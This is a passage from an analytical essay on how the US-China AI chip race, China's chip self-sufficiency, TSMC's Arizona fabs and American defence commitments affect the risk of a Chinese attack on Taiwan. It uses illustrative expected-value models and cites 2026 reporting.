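Some commentators have applied the 1941 lesson to China's oil instead. The American Conservative's *Exploding the Idea That Trump's Wars Can Handle China* warns that American pressure on Venezuela and Iran could repeat Roosevelt's mistake if its purpose is to cut China's oil supply. Hannaford, who makes a similar argument, says that about 80 percent of Iran's crude exports go to China and that China's reserve of more than a billion barrels would last about three months, while Japan's would have lasted two years. An oil cutoff would resemble 1941 much more closely than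 the chip controls do, but it would have little to do with the AI race, and Taiwan has too little oil to be worth fighting for.

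## Does China's growing ability to make its own chips make war more or less likely?

China is learning to make the AI chips that it can't easily buy, and this affects its incentive to attack Taiwan in two opposite ways. A China that could supply itself would have less reason to seize Taiwan's fabs, but it would also lose less if a war destroyed them, which would weaken the silicon shield.

### Which effect is larger

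An attack could end with TSMC's fabs working for China or with the fabs out of action. Let *c* be the chance, as Beijing sees it, of getting them to work. Let *G* be what working fabs would be worth to China, and *L* what China would lose if they stopped. Chips then add this much to the value of an attack:

*c × G − (1 − c) × L*

Self-sufficiency reduces both *G* and *L*. On balance it makes an attack more attractive if

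*(1 − c) × the fall in L > c × the fall in G*

The earlier examples set the value of controlling Taiwan at 1 and the harm to China of losing the best AI chips at 0.02. Suppose that this harm falls to 0.005 once China makes three quarters of its own AI chips, and that the value of working fabs falls from 0.05 to 0.01. If Beijing gives itself a 10 percent chance of running the fabs, its expected harm from losing the chips falls by 0.9 × 0.015 = 0.0135, while its expected gain from the fabs falls by 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004, so self-sufficiency makes war more attractive. On these invented numbers, self-sufficiency makes war less attractive only if Beijing puts its chance of running the fabs above about 27 percent.

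Captured Taiwanese fabs would need foreign machines, parts and chemicals, which suggests China would have little chance of keeping them running. If so, China would gain few chips by seizing them, and making its own chips would mainly reduce what it loses if a war cuts off Taiwan's supply. Self-sufficiency, taken alone, would then raise the risk of war. The same is true if Beijing's aim is to deny the chips to America, because it wouldn't need the fabs to work.

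The effect is small, though. In the example, it adds about 0.01 to the value of an attack, compared with joint costs of war of 0.25. Beijing would then go to war over an expected fall of 0.24 in its chance of winning, rather than 0.25.

### What China can make

SMIC makes its best chips with a process called N+3, which doesn't use extreme ultraviolet machines. According to the research group Epoch AI, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC also gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. It aims to increase its output of 7- and 5-nanometer wafers fivefold in two years, to 100,000 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

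Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's most powerful chip that year, the Ascend 950, does roughly half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, which count a chip with half the H100's speed as half a chip, Huawei will produce about 880,000 in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The gap in practice is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature.

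Huawei announced in September 2026 that its next chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). At the same event, it admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

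Memory currently limits Huawei's output more than SMIC does. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with accelerators. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could supply very little HBM at the start of 2026. Huawei seems to have designed one version of the Ascend 950 around slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. Even so, Epoch AI's figures imply that about 42 percent of Huawei's 2026 compute uses foreign memory, either from an old stockpile or from smugglers. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

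SMIC also lacks the machines to make much more advanced chips. It would stay at about 5 nanometers without a Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine, which Epoch AI doesn't expect before 2030. Chinese scientists are working on a prototype, according to a December 2025 Reuters report carried by SoylentNews. Reuters also reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese firms. The toolmaker NAURA was already testing its etching machines on one of SMIC's 7-nanometer lines.

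China even imports some of the blank silicon wafers on which its chips are made. Beijing wants Chinese chipmakers to buy 70 percent of their large wafers at home by the end of 2026, but China's biggest supplier can meet only 40 percent of domestic demand, according to CNews' *Китай наращивает независимость* (2026). Some of China's most advanced chips still need foreign wafers, and two Japanese companies dominate that market.

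### Chinese chips that came from Taiwan

Chinese companies took nearly 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market in 2025, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes As Domestic Chipmakers Enjoy Bigger Share* (2026). That share overstates China's independence, because many of the chips these companies sold contained Taiwanese silicon. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had got around the export controls and stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a processor's circuits) made at TSMC, as The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reported.

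That stockpile was very large compared with Huawei's output. An Ascend 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two. Based on the production estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Huawei needed about 1.9 million dies for 2024 and 2025 together. The 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take another 860,000, for a total of just under 2.8 million. TSMC's dies could have supplied all 910-series production from 2024 through 2026, although in reality SMIC made some of the dies Huawei used, and some of TSMC's will have failed in assembly. The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, so 2026 is the first year in which China's own fabs have made most of Huawei's new compute.

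### The proposal to keep Chinese designs at home

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that China's Commerce Ministry was asking technology companies about a ban on having their chips made at foreign foundries such as TSMC and Samsung. Xataka's *China va a hacer todo lo posible por ganar la carrera* pointed out that the plan was odd because it would hurt Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, since SMIC isn't ready to fill all their orders. The ministry hadn't confirmed the plan.

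The formal draft that followed in October would instead restrict exports of the technology for designing AI chips at 14 nanometers or better, and companies had to register such exports from 16 October, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Chip designers have to send their designs to a foundry to have chips made, so officials might be able to use the rule against orders to TSMC. But the reported terms did not include an explicit ban on foreign foundries.

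Washington then did much of what Beijing had been considering. After the US rules of 19 November, TSMC halted orders at 16 nanometers and below from Chinese designers without a US license, according to The Business Times' *TSMC reportedly tightens China AI chip curbs*. Some of them had been using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until that day. They can still order 28- and 40-nanometer chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, but new Chinese AI accelerators will now have to come almost entirely from Chinese fabs.

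### Where each side's new compute comes from

If Taiwan's output stopped, the United States and China would each lose some of their new accelerators. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That ratio of about seven to one is higher than the five to one used in the earlier examples. The table gives rough figures for 2026.

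| New AI compute in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Where the silicon comes from |
|---|---|---|
| US: Nvidia and Google chips | about 19 million | TSMC, almost all in Taiwan |
| China: Huawei Ascend 950 | 550,000 | SMIC |
| China: Huawei Ascend 910C | 330,000 | Mostly TSMC dies already in China |
| China: Cambricon | 80,000 | SMIC |
| China: Alibaba and Baidu | 100,000 | Unclear |
| China: Nvidia H200s let into the mainland | up to 100,000 | Taiwan |
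| China: smuggled Nvidia chips | 220,000 | Taiwan |

The American figure is 72 percent of the combined total for Nvidia (23 million) and Google's own accelerators (3 million), assuming that share goes to American data centers. The Google number covers only the second and third quarters, when shipments doubled from 1 million to 2 million, according to Epoch AI. Chips from AMD, Amazon and Google's other two quarters, also made by TSMC, would raise the total.

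The Huawei figures split Epoch AI's 880,000 between Huawei's two generations of chips. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, has a target of up to 300,000 of its better accelerators this year, each with about a quarter of an H100's performance. BTW Media's *China chipmakers take 41% domestic AI accelerator market* reports that Alibaba and Baidu sold roughly 381,000 units in 2025. The table uses that figure, on the assumption that these chips perform like Cambricon's.

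Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The table uses a third of the median to represent an average year.

On these figures, China would lose about 23 percent of its new AI compute if Taiwan's output stopped. The share is 16 percent with the lowest smuggling estimate, and 43 percent with the highest if TSMC also makes all the chips for Alibaba and Baidu. American companies would lose between 85 and 100 percent of theirs. The loss would be 85 percent if TSMC's Arizona plants and other suppliers could finish 15 percent of the chips without Taiwan, which is probably optimistic given how much packaging happens there.

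China's true exposure is somewhat higher than 23 percent because the table leaves out the chips Chinese companies rent abroad and the weaker Nvidia cards they can buy without a license. TSMC makes nearly all of those too.

China's reliance on chips from Taiwan also depended heavily on Beijing's own decisions. If Beijing had let in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, chips from Taiwan would have made up about 46 percent of China's new compute instead of 23 percent.

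China is less well placed than the percentages suggest. After a cutoff in a year like 2026, it would still add about 1.06 million H100-equivalents, but that is less than 6 percent of what American companies normally add. American companies would therefore still add more compute than China if they kept 6 percent of their supply. An attack would slow them enormously, but China's fabs are too small for it to take the lead by producing more.

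### Why half-finished self-sufficiency is different

A war would probably also cut off the foreign machines, parts, wafers and memory that Chinese fabs use, so China could lose part of its own production along with Taiwan's. The next table shows 100 units of new AI chips at three stages. The numbers are invented, except for the 25 units from Taiwan in the middle row, which roughly match the ledger.

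| Stage | From Taiwan | Made in China with foreign inputs | Made in China without them | Lost at once | Lost within a few years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Half-finished | 25 | 70 | 5 | 25 | 95 |
| Self-sufficient | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

While China can make only some of its own chips, most of the loss would still occur, but later. Chinese fabs would run on the machines and stocks they had, then lose output as parts wore out and materials ran short. No one knows how long this would take. Chinese suppliers would improve under pressure and smugglers would help, so 95 is an upper limit.

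How much this reassures Beijing depends on how far ahead it looks. Leaders who expected a short war, or who thought AGI would settle the race within two years, might care only about the 25 units. If they expected years of blockade and sanctions, they would count nearly all 95 and see little difference between a half-finished chip industry and dependence. War would also put at risk an industry that China has spent hundreds of billions of yuan building.

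Partial self-sufficiency could temporarily strengthen China's motive to seize Taiwan's fabs. China needs its own engineers, tools and chemicals to run captured fabs, and it is acquiring them while it still wants better chips than SMIC can make. If its chance of running the fabs rose from 5 to 20 percent while their value to it fell from 0.05 to 0.03, the expected gain from seizing them would rise from 0.0025 to 0.006. This applies mainly to TSMC's older lines, since the newest ones need extreme ultraviolet machines that China can neither build nor service.

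### What a war would still cost China

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would disrupt Chinese chip production much less than Taiwan's, because it is hard to stop Chinese fabs without bombing them. That is plausible for the first months, but disrupted chip production is only one way a war would hurt China, and AI chips are a small part of China's imports.

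Outside AI, China depends on foreign chips more than the United States does. Epoch AI traced chips through the two economies and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain, including one that starts in Taiwan. The ledger shows the opposite for AI accelerators. China is probably more exposed outside AI because its factories put huge numbers of imported chips into phones, computers and cars, many of them for export.

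Customers in mainland China still accounted for 7 percent of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026). Chinese factories also receive Taiwanese chips that foreign companies paid for, so China's dependence on Taiwan is greater than this figure indicates. China has a poor record of meeting its targets for replacing such imports. It aimed to make 40 percent of its chips by 2020, but in 2023 the Council on Foreign Relations put the actual share at about 16 percent.

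Losing its whole AI industry would do little damage to China's economy. Its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. A full break with the West would cost China far more, according to the estimate Copeland cited, and sanctions would cause much of that damage whether or not SMIC could make a good accelerator. A war would probably also bring a global depression, as Hammond and the Council on Foreign Relations both warned, and China would lose many of its remaining customers.

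Self-sufficiency in AI chips therefore removes one of the smaller costs of war. Even the larger costs may not always restrain Beijing. According to the same Council on Foreign Relations article, China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage.

### Two readings of the same trend

China plans a national network of data centers that would get at least 80 percent of its technology, including chips, from Chinese suppliers and cost about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. Sherry Hsiao, at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees signs that China already assumes it will have to build its AI industry without Taiwan's chipmakers. This fits her doubt that Beijing wants to capture the island's fabs.

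That is a good argument against the seizure motive. But a government that expected a war to wreck the fabs would also want its companies to learn to do without them, and sooner than a government that expected peace would. A government that only feared more American export controls would want the same.

Beijing's limits on H200 imports are weak evidence that it is not planning a war soon. A government planning one should want as many accelerators as it can get first, just as Japan wanted oil. Beijing has let in only a small number, even though the stock in Hong Kong equals about two thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. This looks more like patient industrial policy than preparation for a war next year. The evidence is weaker still because Hong Kong is Chinese territory, and Beijing could quickly move the chips across the border if it needed them.

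The risk also depends on which country stops relying on Taiwan's chips first. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that if China does so much faster than the United States, the Americans will be far more vulnerable to any disruption there. For some years a war could then cripple American AI and leave Chinese AI nearly untouched. China's motive to deny the United States those chips would be strongest just when its own dependence on Taiwan, the "silicon shield", deterred it least. If American companies got there first, destroying the fabs would do them little harm, and China's self-sufficiency would matter much less. If Beijing expected to get there first, it would have a reason to wait, since a war before then would cut off foreign inputs it still needs. On present estimates, neither country will end its reliance on Taiwan before 2030.

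## Does America's dependence on Taiwanese chips make it likelier to defend the island?

If Taiwan's fabs stopped production, American companies would lose nearly all their new AI chips, so Washington has a stronger reason to keep China from attacking than it had ten years ago. Beijing may conclude that the United States would fight, and decide against a war it might have risked against Taiwan alone. This is the main argument that the AI race makes war less likely.

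Sherry Hsiao argued in a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Beijing wanted the island long before language models existed, and Xi has tied his personal legacy to getting it. She notes that OpenAI had TSMC make Jalapeño, its first in-house AI chip, and that American dependence goes well beyond TSMC's fabs. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 suppliers and partners in Taiwan. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, says Taiwanese companies also build about 90 percent of the world's AI servers, according to La Prensa's *Inteligencia artificial*.

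### What a likelier American intervention is worth

The earlier example of preventive war set the value of controlling Taiwan at 1 and gave Beijing a 0.5 chance of winning at a cost of 0.10. Those two figures can be averages over what the Americans might do. Suppose that if the United States stays out, Beijing has a 0.8 chance of winning at a cost of 0.04, and if the United States fights, a 0.3 chance at a cost of 0.14. An attack is then worth 0.76 to Beijing without American intervention and 0.16 with it. If Beijing puts the chance of intervention at *p*, the attack is worth

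*0.76(1 − p) + 0.16p = 0.76 − 0.6p*

At 60 percent this comes to 0.40, as in the earlier example. If the AI race raises the chance to 70 percent, the result falls to 0.34. That 0.06 drop is three times the 0.02 assumed for the loss of China's best AI chips in the export controls example. The race may therefore affect Beijing's decision more through American willingness to fight than through China's chip supply.

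But the same dependence gives Beijing something to gain from an attack, which would set American AI back. The table adds this gain, again with invented numbers.

| Case | Chance that the US fights | Value to Beijing of the harm to American AI | Value of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI race | 60% | 0 | 0.40 |
| AI race, and Beijing cares little about it | 70% | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| AI race, and Beijing cares a lot about it | 70% | 0.10 | 0.44 |

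American dependence protects Taiwan here as long as Beijing values the harm to American AI at less than 0.06. It is doubtful that China's leaders expect AGI soon, so the middle row is probably closer to the truth today than the last one. If they came to expect it soon, the result could reverse even if American policy stayed the same.

The protective effect is also limited if Beijing already assumes the United States will intervene, because AI can't raise that expectation much. If Beijing already puts the chance of intervention at 95 percent, AI could lower the value of an attack by at most 0.03.

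A more committed America would also turn more attacks into wars between two nuclear powers. Suppose the chance of a Chinese attack in a given year is 2 percent and the chance that America intervenes is 60 percent. The chance of a US–China war is then 1.2 percent. If the chance of intervention rises to 70 percent, the chance of an attack has to fall below about 1.7 percent for a US–China war to become less likely. So greater American willingness to fight lowers the risk of that war only if Beijing notices and becomes considerably less likely to attack.

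### Would Washington really fight for chips?

McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, a paper for the think tank Defense Priorities, argued that dependence on Taiwanese chips shouldn't make America likelier to defend the island. He was writing about chips in general, since the paper came out two days before the October 2022 chip rules and about two months before ChatGPT. He cited an industry study estimating that a year without Taiwan's foundries would cost electronics makers $490 billion in revenue, and a RAND study estimating that a year of severe war with China would shrink the American economy by 5 to 10 percent. The American economy was then worth about $25 trillion, so even a 5 percent loss would be $1.25 trillion, before counting the dead or the risk of nuclear war.

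The AI boom has made losing the chips more damaging since then, but probably not by enough to change the result of the comparison. However, the comparison omits the outcome that supporters of a strong commitment want, which is for the threat of war to prevent both the war and the chip shortage. A threat can be worth making even if carrying it out would do more harm than good, provided the other side believes it.

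McCallion answers that Beijing would have good reason not to believe it. He thinks China cares far more about Taiwan than the United States does, and that if China were willing to fight the US military, it would hardly hesitate over semiconductors. This is compatible with Hsiao's claim about how the stakes have changed, because AI can raise America's stake a good deal and still leave it below China's.

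Dependence on Taiwan's chips gives Washington a very strong reason to prevent a war but a much weaker one to join it after it has begun, which makes a threat to intervene less credible. Once missiles are falling on Taiwan, the fabs have probably stopped, and American intervention wouldn't restart them. Jared McKinney and Mark Rosenblatt, in RealClearPolicy's *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'*, describe the shield as meant to work like Kuwait's oil in 1990, which was too important for the United States to leave in Iraqi hands. But Kuwait's oil was still in the ground after the war, and although retreating Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of wells, crews had put out the fires by November 1991. A wrecked leading-edge fab would take far longer to replace.

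The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argues that a country determined to win the AI race can't let its chief rival control the industry the race depends on. This would be a reason to fight even if the chips were lost. But China probably couldn't run the captured fabs, which weakens the argument.

Chips are a better reason to intervene against a blockade than against an invasion. The fabs would still be standing, American companies would be running out of accelerators, and escorting ships or flying in materials could restore supply. So if AI makes Washington more likely to fight, the effect is probably largest for a blockade and smallest for an invasion that opens with heavy bombardment.

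### What Washington said and did in 2026

American AI depended on Taiwan more heavily in 2026 than ever before, so if dependence makes American leaders more protective of the island, it should have affected their policy that year. In January, Washington launched the Pax Silica declaration on secure chip supply chains, with Taiwan's support. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* predicts that the declaration will deepen the two economies' reliance on each other. Taiwan also agreed to invest $250 billion in the American chip industry as part of a trade deal, according to Fortune.

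Trump then withheld the $14 billion arms package during his visit to Beijing in May. It includes Patriot interceptors and other air-defense missiles and had been ready for his signature since January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China*. He said he and Xi had discussed arms sales "in great detail", and described China as "a very, very powerful, big country" and Taiwan as "a very small island". Rubio, meanwhile, said that taking Taiwan by force would be "a terrible mistake".

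In the same Fox News interview, Trump came close to saying whether America would defend Taiwan, a question that strategic ambiguity leaves open. The Korean agency Newspim reported that he did not want somebody to declare independence because America stood behind them, and then to have to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war. He thought China would do nothing while he was in office but might act afterwards, and he wanted all of Taiwan's chipmakers to move to the United States. Trump seems to see dependence on Taiwan mainly as a reason to relocate the industry.

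Xi visited Washington in September, and Trump played down the Taiwan issue. Beijing wanted him to say that the United States "opposes" Taiwanese independence, which is stronger than the usual "does not support". Taiwan's representative in Washington, Alexander Yui, said the Americans had not agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s envoy prods Trump administration on stalled arms sale*. Chinese diplomats did get the 1951 Treaty of San Francisco removed from display during the leaders' visit to the National Archives. In that treaty, Japan gave up Taiwan without specifying who would receive it. The American ambassador to China then said that Trump had asked Xi whether he wanted to buy American weapons. Trump disputed this but then suggested that selling arms to Beijing might be a good idea, and the State Department pointed out that US law forbids it.

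Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's state news agency reported that Trump told Xi the United States does not support Taiwan independence, which is the old wording. Beijing's account was the only one available that day. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) explains why the choice of verb matters.

US cooperation with Taiwan continued below the presidential level and grew in some areas. Wu and Lai (2026), in *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*, report that the de facto American embassy in Taipei published a photograph of the US and Taiwanese coast guards on a joint patrol. Washington rarely acknowledges such patrols. Taiwan received its first two long-delayed F-16V fighters in October and three more in early November. The $11 billion arms package from December 2025 was also moving ahead.

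It is hard to tell how much of the delay to the $14 billion arms package is political. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defense analyst, told Wu and Lai that American factories can't make enough missiles while the war with Iran uses them up. UA.News' *Trump has yet to approve $14 billion Taiwan arms sale* reports that officials were checking whether American stocks were sufficient and might split the package into smaller parts. But Trump said approval "depends on China", and Beijing will probably believe him.

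There is little evidence from 2026 that AI has made American leaders more willing to fight for Taiwan. They kept the formal policy and much of the practical cooperation, but they would probably have done so without an AI race. The president's own comments suggested less willingness to fight. Polls in Taiwan over the past five years, which cover the whole AI boom, have consistently found that about half the public expects American troops to come and half doesn't. Beijing's estimate of whether America would fight matters more than Taiwan's, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows it.

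### What moving production to Arizona does

TSMC has expanded its plans for Arizona from three fabs to ten. It planned to spend $65 billion on the first three, then added three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research center for $100 billion. In July 2026 it promised another $100 billion for four fabs that will make chips at 2 nanometers and below, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Boosts Arizona Investment by US$100B* (2026).

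Only one of TSMC's ten Arizona plants was in production when the company announced the last four. That plant has made 4-nanometer chips since late 2024. The second is built and should start making 3-nanometer chips in the second half of 2027, shortly after new 3-nanometer lines start up in Taiwan, Focus Taiwan reported in April. In January, TSMC was still applying for a permit for its fourth fab and for a packaging plant. The Arizona site produced its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025. Because these wafers still need packaging in Taiwan, David Feith, a former White House official, told a Taipei forum not to believe a rumor that America would stop needing Taiwan within 18 months (Fan 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*).

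Trump has said he expects the United States to have 50 percent of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in January 2029, though in the May interview he put it at 40 to 50 percent. In April 2025, before the latest expansion, TSMC said it aimed to have about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometers and below in Arizona once the site is complete (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*). The company announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and took about four and a half years to bring it into production. At that pace, the fabs announced in July 2026 would open in early 2031, two years after Trump leaves office. Hsiao doubts that Taiwanese investment will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, and mentions shortages of labor and water.

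Once the Arizona fabs open, cutting off Taiwan will do less harm to American AI, so Beijing will gain less by attacking if it wants to cause that harm. Washington will also have less reason to defend the island. In the table above, the fabs slowly move the United States from the bottom two rows back towards the first. This makes an attack less attractive if Beijing cares a lot about the AI race (0.44 falls to 0.40) and more attractive if it cares little (0.36 rises to 0.40). If Chinese leaders are sceptical of AGI, reshoring therefore makes Taiwan slightly less safe, although it protects the American economy either way.

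Taiwan's government seems to share this worry, since its laws keep the most advanced processes on the island. McKinney and Rosenblatt disagree. They wanted TSMC to move some of its research abroad as well as its factories, so that an invasion would leave China without leading-edge production while its rivals still had it. They conceded that this might give Beijing a short-term reason to invade sooner, but thought it better to take that risk before the PLA grew stronger.

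Lyle Goldstein, who also works at Defense Priorities, fears that TSMC's investment in Arizona will tie the United States more closely to Taiwan. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein 2026), which Asia Times published in November, he welcomes the new factories but warns that the investment could help draw the United States into a war and may come to look like "a large bribe" for American protection. In his view, guarding TSMC's plants in Taiwan can't justify military intervention against a nuclear-armed and highly motivated China.

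Goldstein's worry seems to conflict with the usual one, that the Arizona fabs will make Americans lose interest in Taiwan, but the two probably apply at different times. For the next several years the fabs will need engineers, packaging and new process technology from Taiwan, and members of Congress will have thousands of local jobs to protect. A war over Taiwan would endanger both. Once the fabs can package their own chips and keep their processes up to date, the connection will weaken. TSMC says it wants an "independent" cluster in Arizona, but it has good commercial reasons to keep its research in Taiwan.

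### Can a firmer commitment provoke Beijing?

McCallion thinks an American promise to fight for Taiwan, meant to deter Beijing, could backfire, because forces take years to build and deploy, and Beijing might attack before they arrive.

On the numbers above, Beijing's chance of winning is 0.5 if it thinks American intervention is 60 percent likely, and 0.3 if it is certain of intervention. That fall of 0.2 is smaller than the joint costs of war, which the earlier examples put at 0.25, so a promise to intervene wouldn't by itself make it worthwhile for Beijing to attack first. A promise also takes effect as soon as the president makes it, which leaves Beijing no time to act before it. But if Washington also announced a buildup that would cut Beijing's chance against American forces from 0.3 to 0.2 within a few years, the total fall would be 0.3, which is enough to make attacking first worthwhile.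 On these figures, the danger comes from a large buildup that is public long before it is finished.

A promise to defend Taiwan can also provoke Beijing if Beijing reads it as support for independence. Since 2005, Chinese law has provided for force if peaceful unification becomes impossible. An unconditional guarantee might convince Beijing that it has become impossible, and might also encourage a Taiwanese president to take risks. McCallion wanted Washington to avoid such a guarantee, visits by senior officials and major deployments while it built up chip production at home.

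Brookings (2026) and RAND commissioned five papers on American policy towards Taiwan. All five authors recommended changes because China's pressure on the island is growing, but they disagreed about the direction. Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at Brookings, worries about too little American commitment. He told Bloomberg in October that the uncertainty Trump has created helps China convince the Taiwanese that they are alone.

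Hsiao recommends a milder step than a guarantee, which is for Washington to use its dependence on Taiwan's chips to make a "business case" for stability in the strait, both to Americans and to Beijing. This is unlikely to provoke anyone because it needs no new troops and doesn't touch the question of independence, and it might persuade Beijing that the United States has a practical reason to intervene. The drawback is that explaining how badly the United States needs Taiwan's chips also reveals how much damage an attack would do.

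## What do Beijing's own words and actions show?

Western analysts writing about AI and Taiwan mostly reason about what a rational Beijing would want. Chinese leaders have said a great deal about Taiwan and a fair amount about AI, but their best-documented statements don't connect the two. The best-known Chinese call to take Taiwan for its chips came in 2022 from an economist who was worried about sanctions, not AI.

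### The legal grounds for force

China's legislature passed the Anti-Secession Law in March 2005. It is the main legal basis for an attack on Taiwan, and under the text in JURIST's *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) the state "shall employ non-peaceful means" in any of three situations:

- Supporters of "Taiwan independence" bring about the island's secession, under any name or by any means.
- A major incident occurs that would entail secession.
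- No possibility of peaceful reunification remains.

Wang Zhaoguo, a senior legislator, told his colleagues that China needed the Anti-Secession Law because Taiwan was increasingly using "legal" routes to independence, such as a referendum or a constitutional amendment, according to RANE's *China, Taiwan and the Anti-Secession Law* (2005).

Beijing's white papers on Taiwan give similar reasons for using force. The 2000 paper added foreign occupation of the island and an indefinite refusal by Taipei to negotiate. The August 2022 paper, issued a week after Nancy Pelosi's visit, called force a last resort against provocation by separatists or "external forces". CSIS's *Employing "Non-Peaceful" Means Against Taiwan* describes how Beijing cited the 2005 Anti-Secession Law again in June 2024, when it issued guidelines for punishing leaders and advocates of independence as criminals. Chips were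 by then a major dispute between Beijing and Washington, but Beijing's stated grounds were still political.

These texts are good evidence of how Beijing would justify a war but weaker evidence of why it would start one. Beijing alone decides when the possibilities for peaceful reunification have run out, so that ground for war is very flexible. The State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, would make the decision and need only report it to the legislature afterwards. Leaders who wanted a war because of AI could cite this ground without mentioning AI.

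### What Xi has told foreign leaders

At the May 2026 summit, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and said independence and peace are "as irreconcilable as fire and water", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Some news reports said he warned of a "highly dangerous situation", while the ministry's English text uses "great jeopardy". The ministry's account does not mention chips or AI. The American account left out Taiwan, though an official later said that both sides had repeated their long-standing positions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Xi's threat to Trump cements Taiwan as top risk to US-China ties*.

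Chinese and foreign analysts gave political explanations for Xi's warning to Trump over Taiwan. Wu Xinbo, a Shanghai scholar who has advised China's Foreign Ministry, said Xi wanted the United States to stop selling arms to Taiwan and declare that it opposes Taiwanese independence. Analysts quoted in AP's *What to know about Xi's warning to Trump over the 'Taiwan Question'* (2026) pointed to closer defense ties between Washington and Taipei. George Chen, a consultant, thought Xi was setting boundaries and had no interest in military action, "at least not yet" (Military Times' *China fires verbal warning shot at US over Taiwan* (2026)).

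The absence of AI from the May text is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the two governments agreed that month on the importance of AI safety measures, but the ministry's account of the talks doesn't mention that either. Beijing also released Xi's remarks on Taiwan before the meeting ended, so it clearly chose them for an audience.

Xi's later statements follow the same pattern. At the White House in September he urged Trump to oppose Taiwanese independence, his first public request for that change, though Beijing had asked privately in 2025 (Gan and Jiang, 2026, *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*). On 12 November he promised to pursue reunification peacefully and didn't mention force, while Taiwan counted 29 Chinese military aircraft around the island the same day (IBTimes UK, *Xi Jinping Issues Chilling Taiwan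 Warning*). A week later in Shenzhen he listed AI among areas for cooperation and warned separately of "great turbulence" over Taiwan (ABC News, 2026, *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan*). If Xi saw American AI as a reason to attack Taiwan, he might well hide it, but publicly presenting AI as an area for cooperation would be an unusual way to prepare people for a war over it.

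Xi's most revealing reported remark is also harder to verify. In April 2023 he told Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, that Washington was trying to "goad Beijing into attacking Taiwan", according to a Financial Times report summarized in TRT World's *Xi said US trying to 'goad Beijing' into attacking Taiwan* (2024). The report came out 14 months after the meeting, but it relied on several sources. Asia Financial's *Xi Claimed That 'The US Wants China to Invade Taiwan'* noted that retired Chinese officers and academics had made the same claim. So Xi probably said something like it. He may not have believed it, since a Chinese leader gains by persuading Europeans that America is the troublemaker.

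If Xi does believe that Washington wants him to attack Taiwan, he has a reason not to. Bell (2024), in *Making sense of Xi's claim that the US is 'goading' China*, observes that Xi was claiming to refuse the bait. The belief also fits badly with the idea that Beijing would attack to deny the US Taiwan's chips, because if Washington depended on the island's fabs, it would be foolish to provoke an attack on them. But Xi may also conclude that a clash is inevitable, which would make him more willing to fight early. Bell reports fears that Xi's shrinking inner circle has warped his view of the world. If those fears are right, the remark is better evidence for a war by misjudgment than for any motive connected with chips.

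### The economist who wanted to seize TSMC

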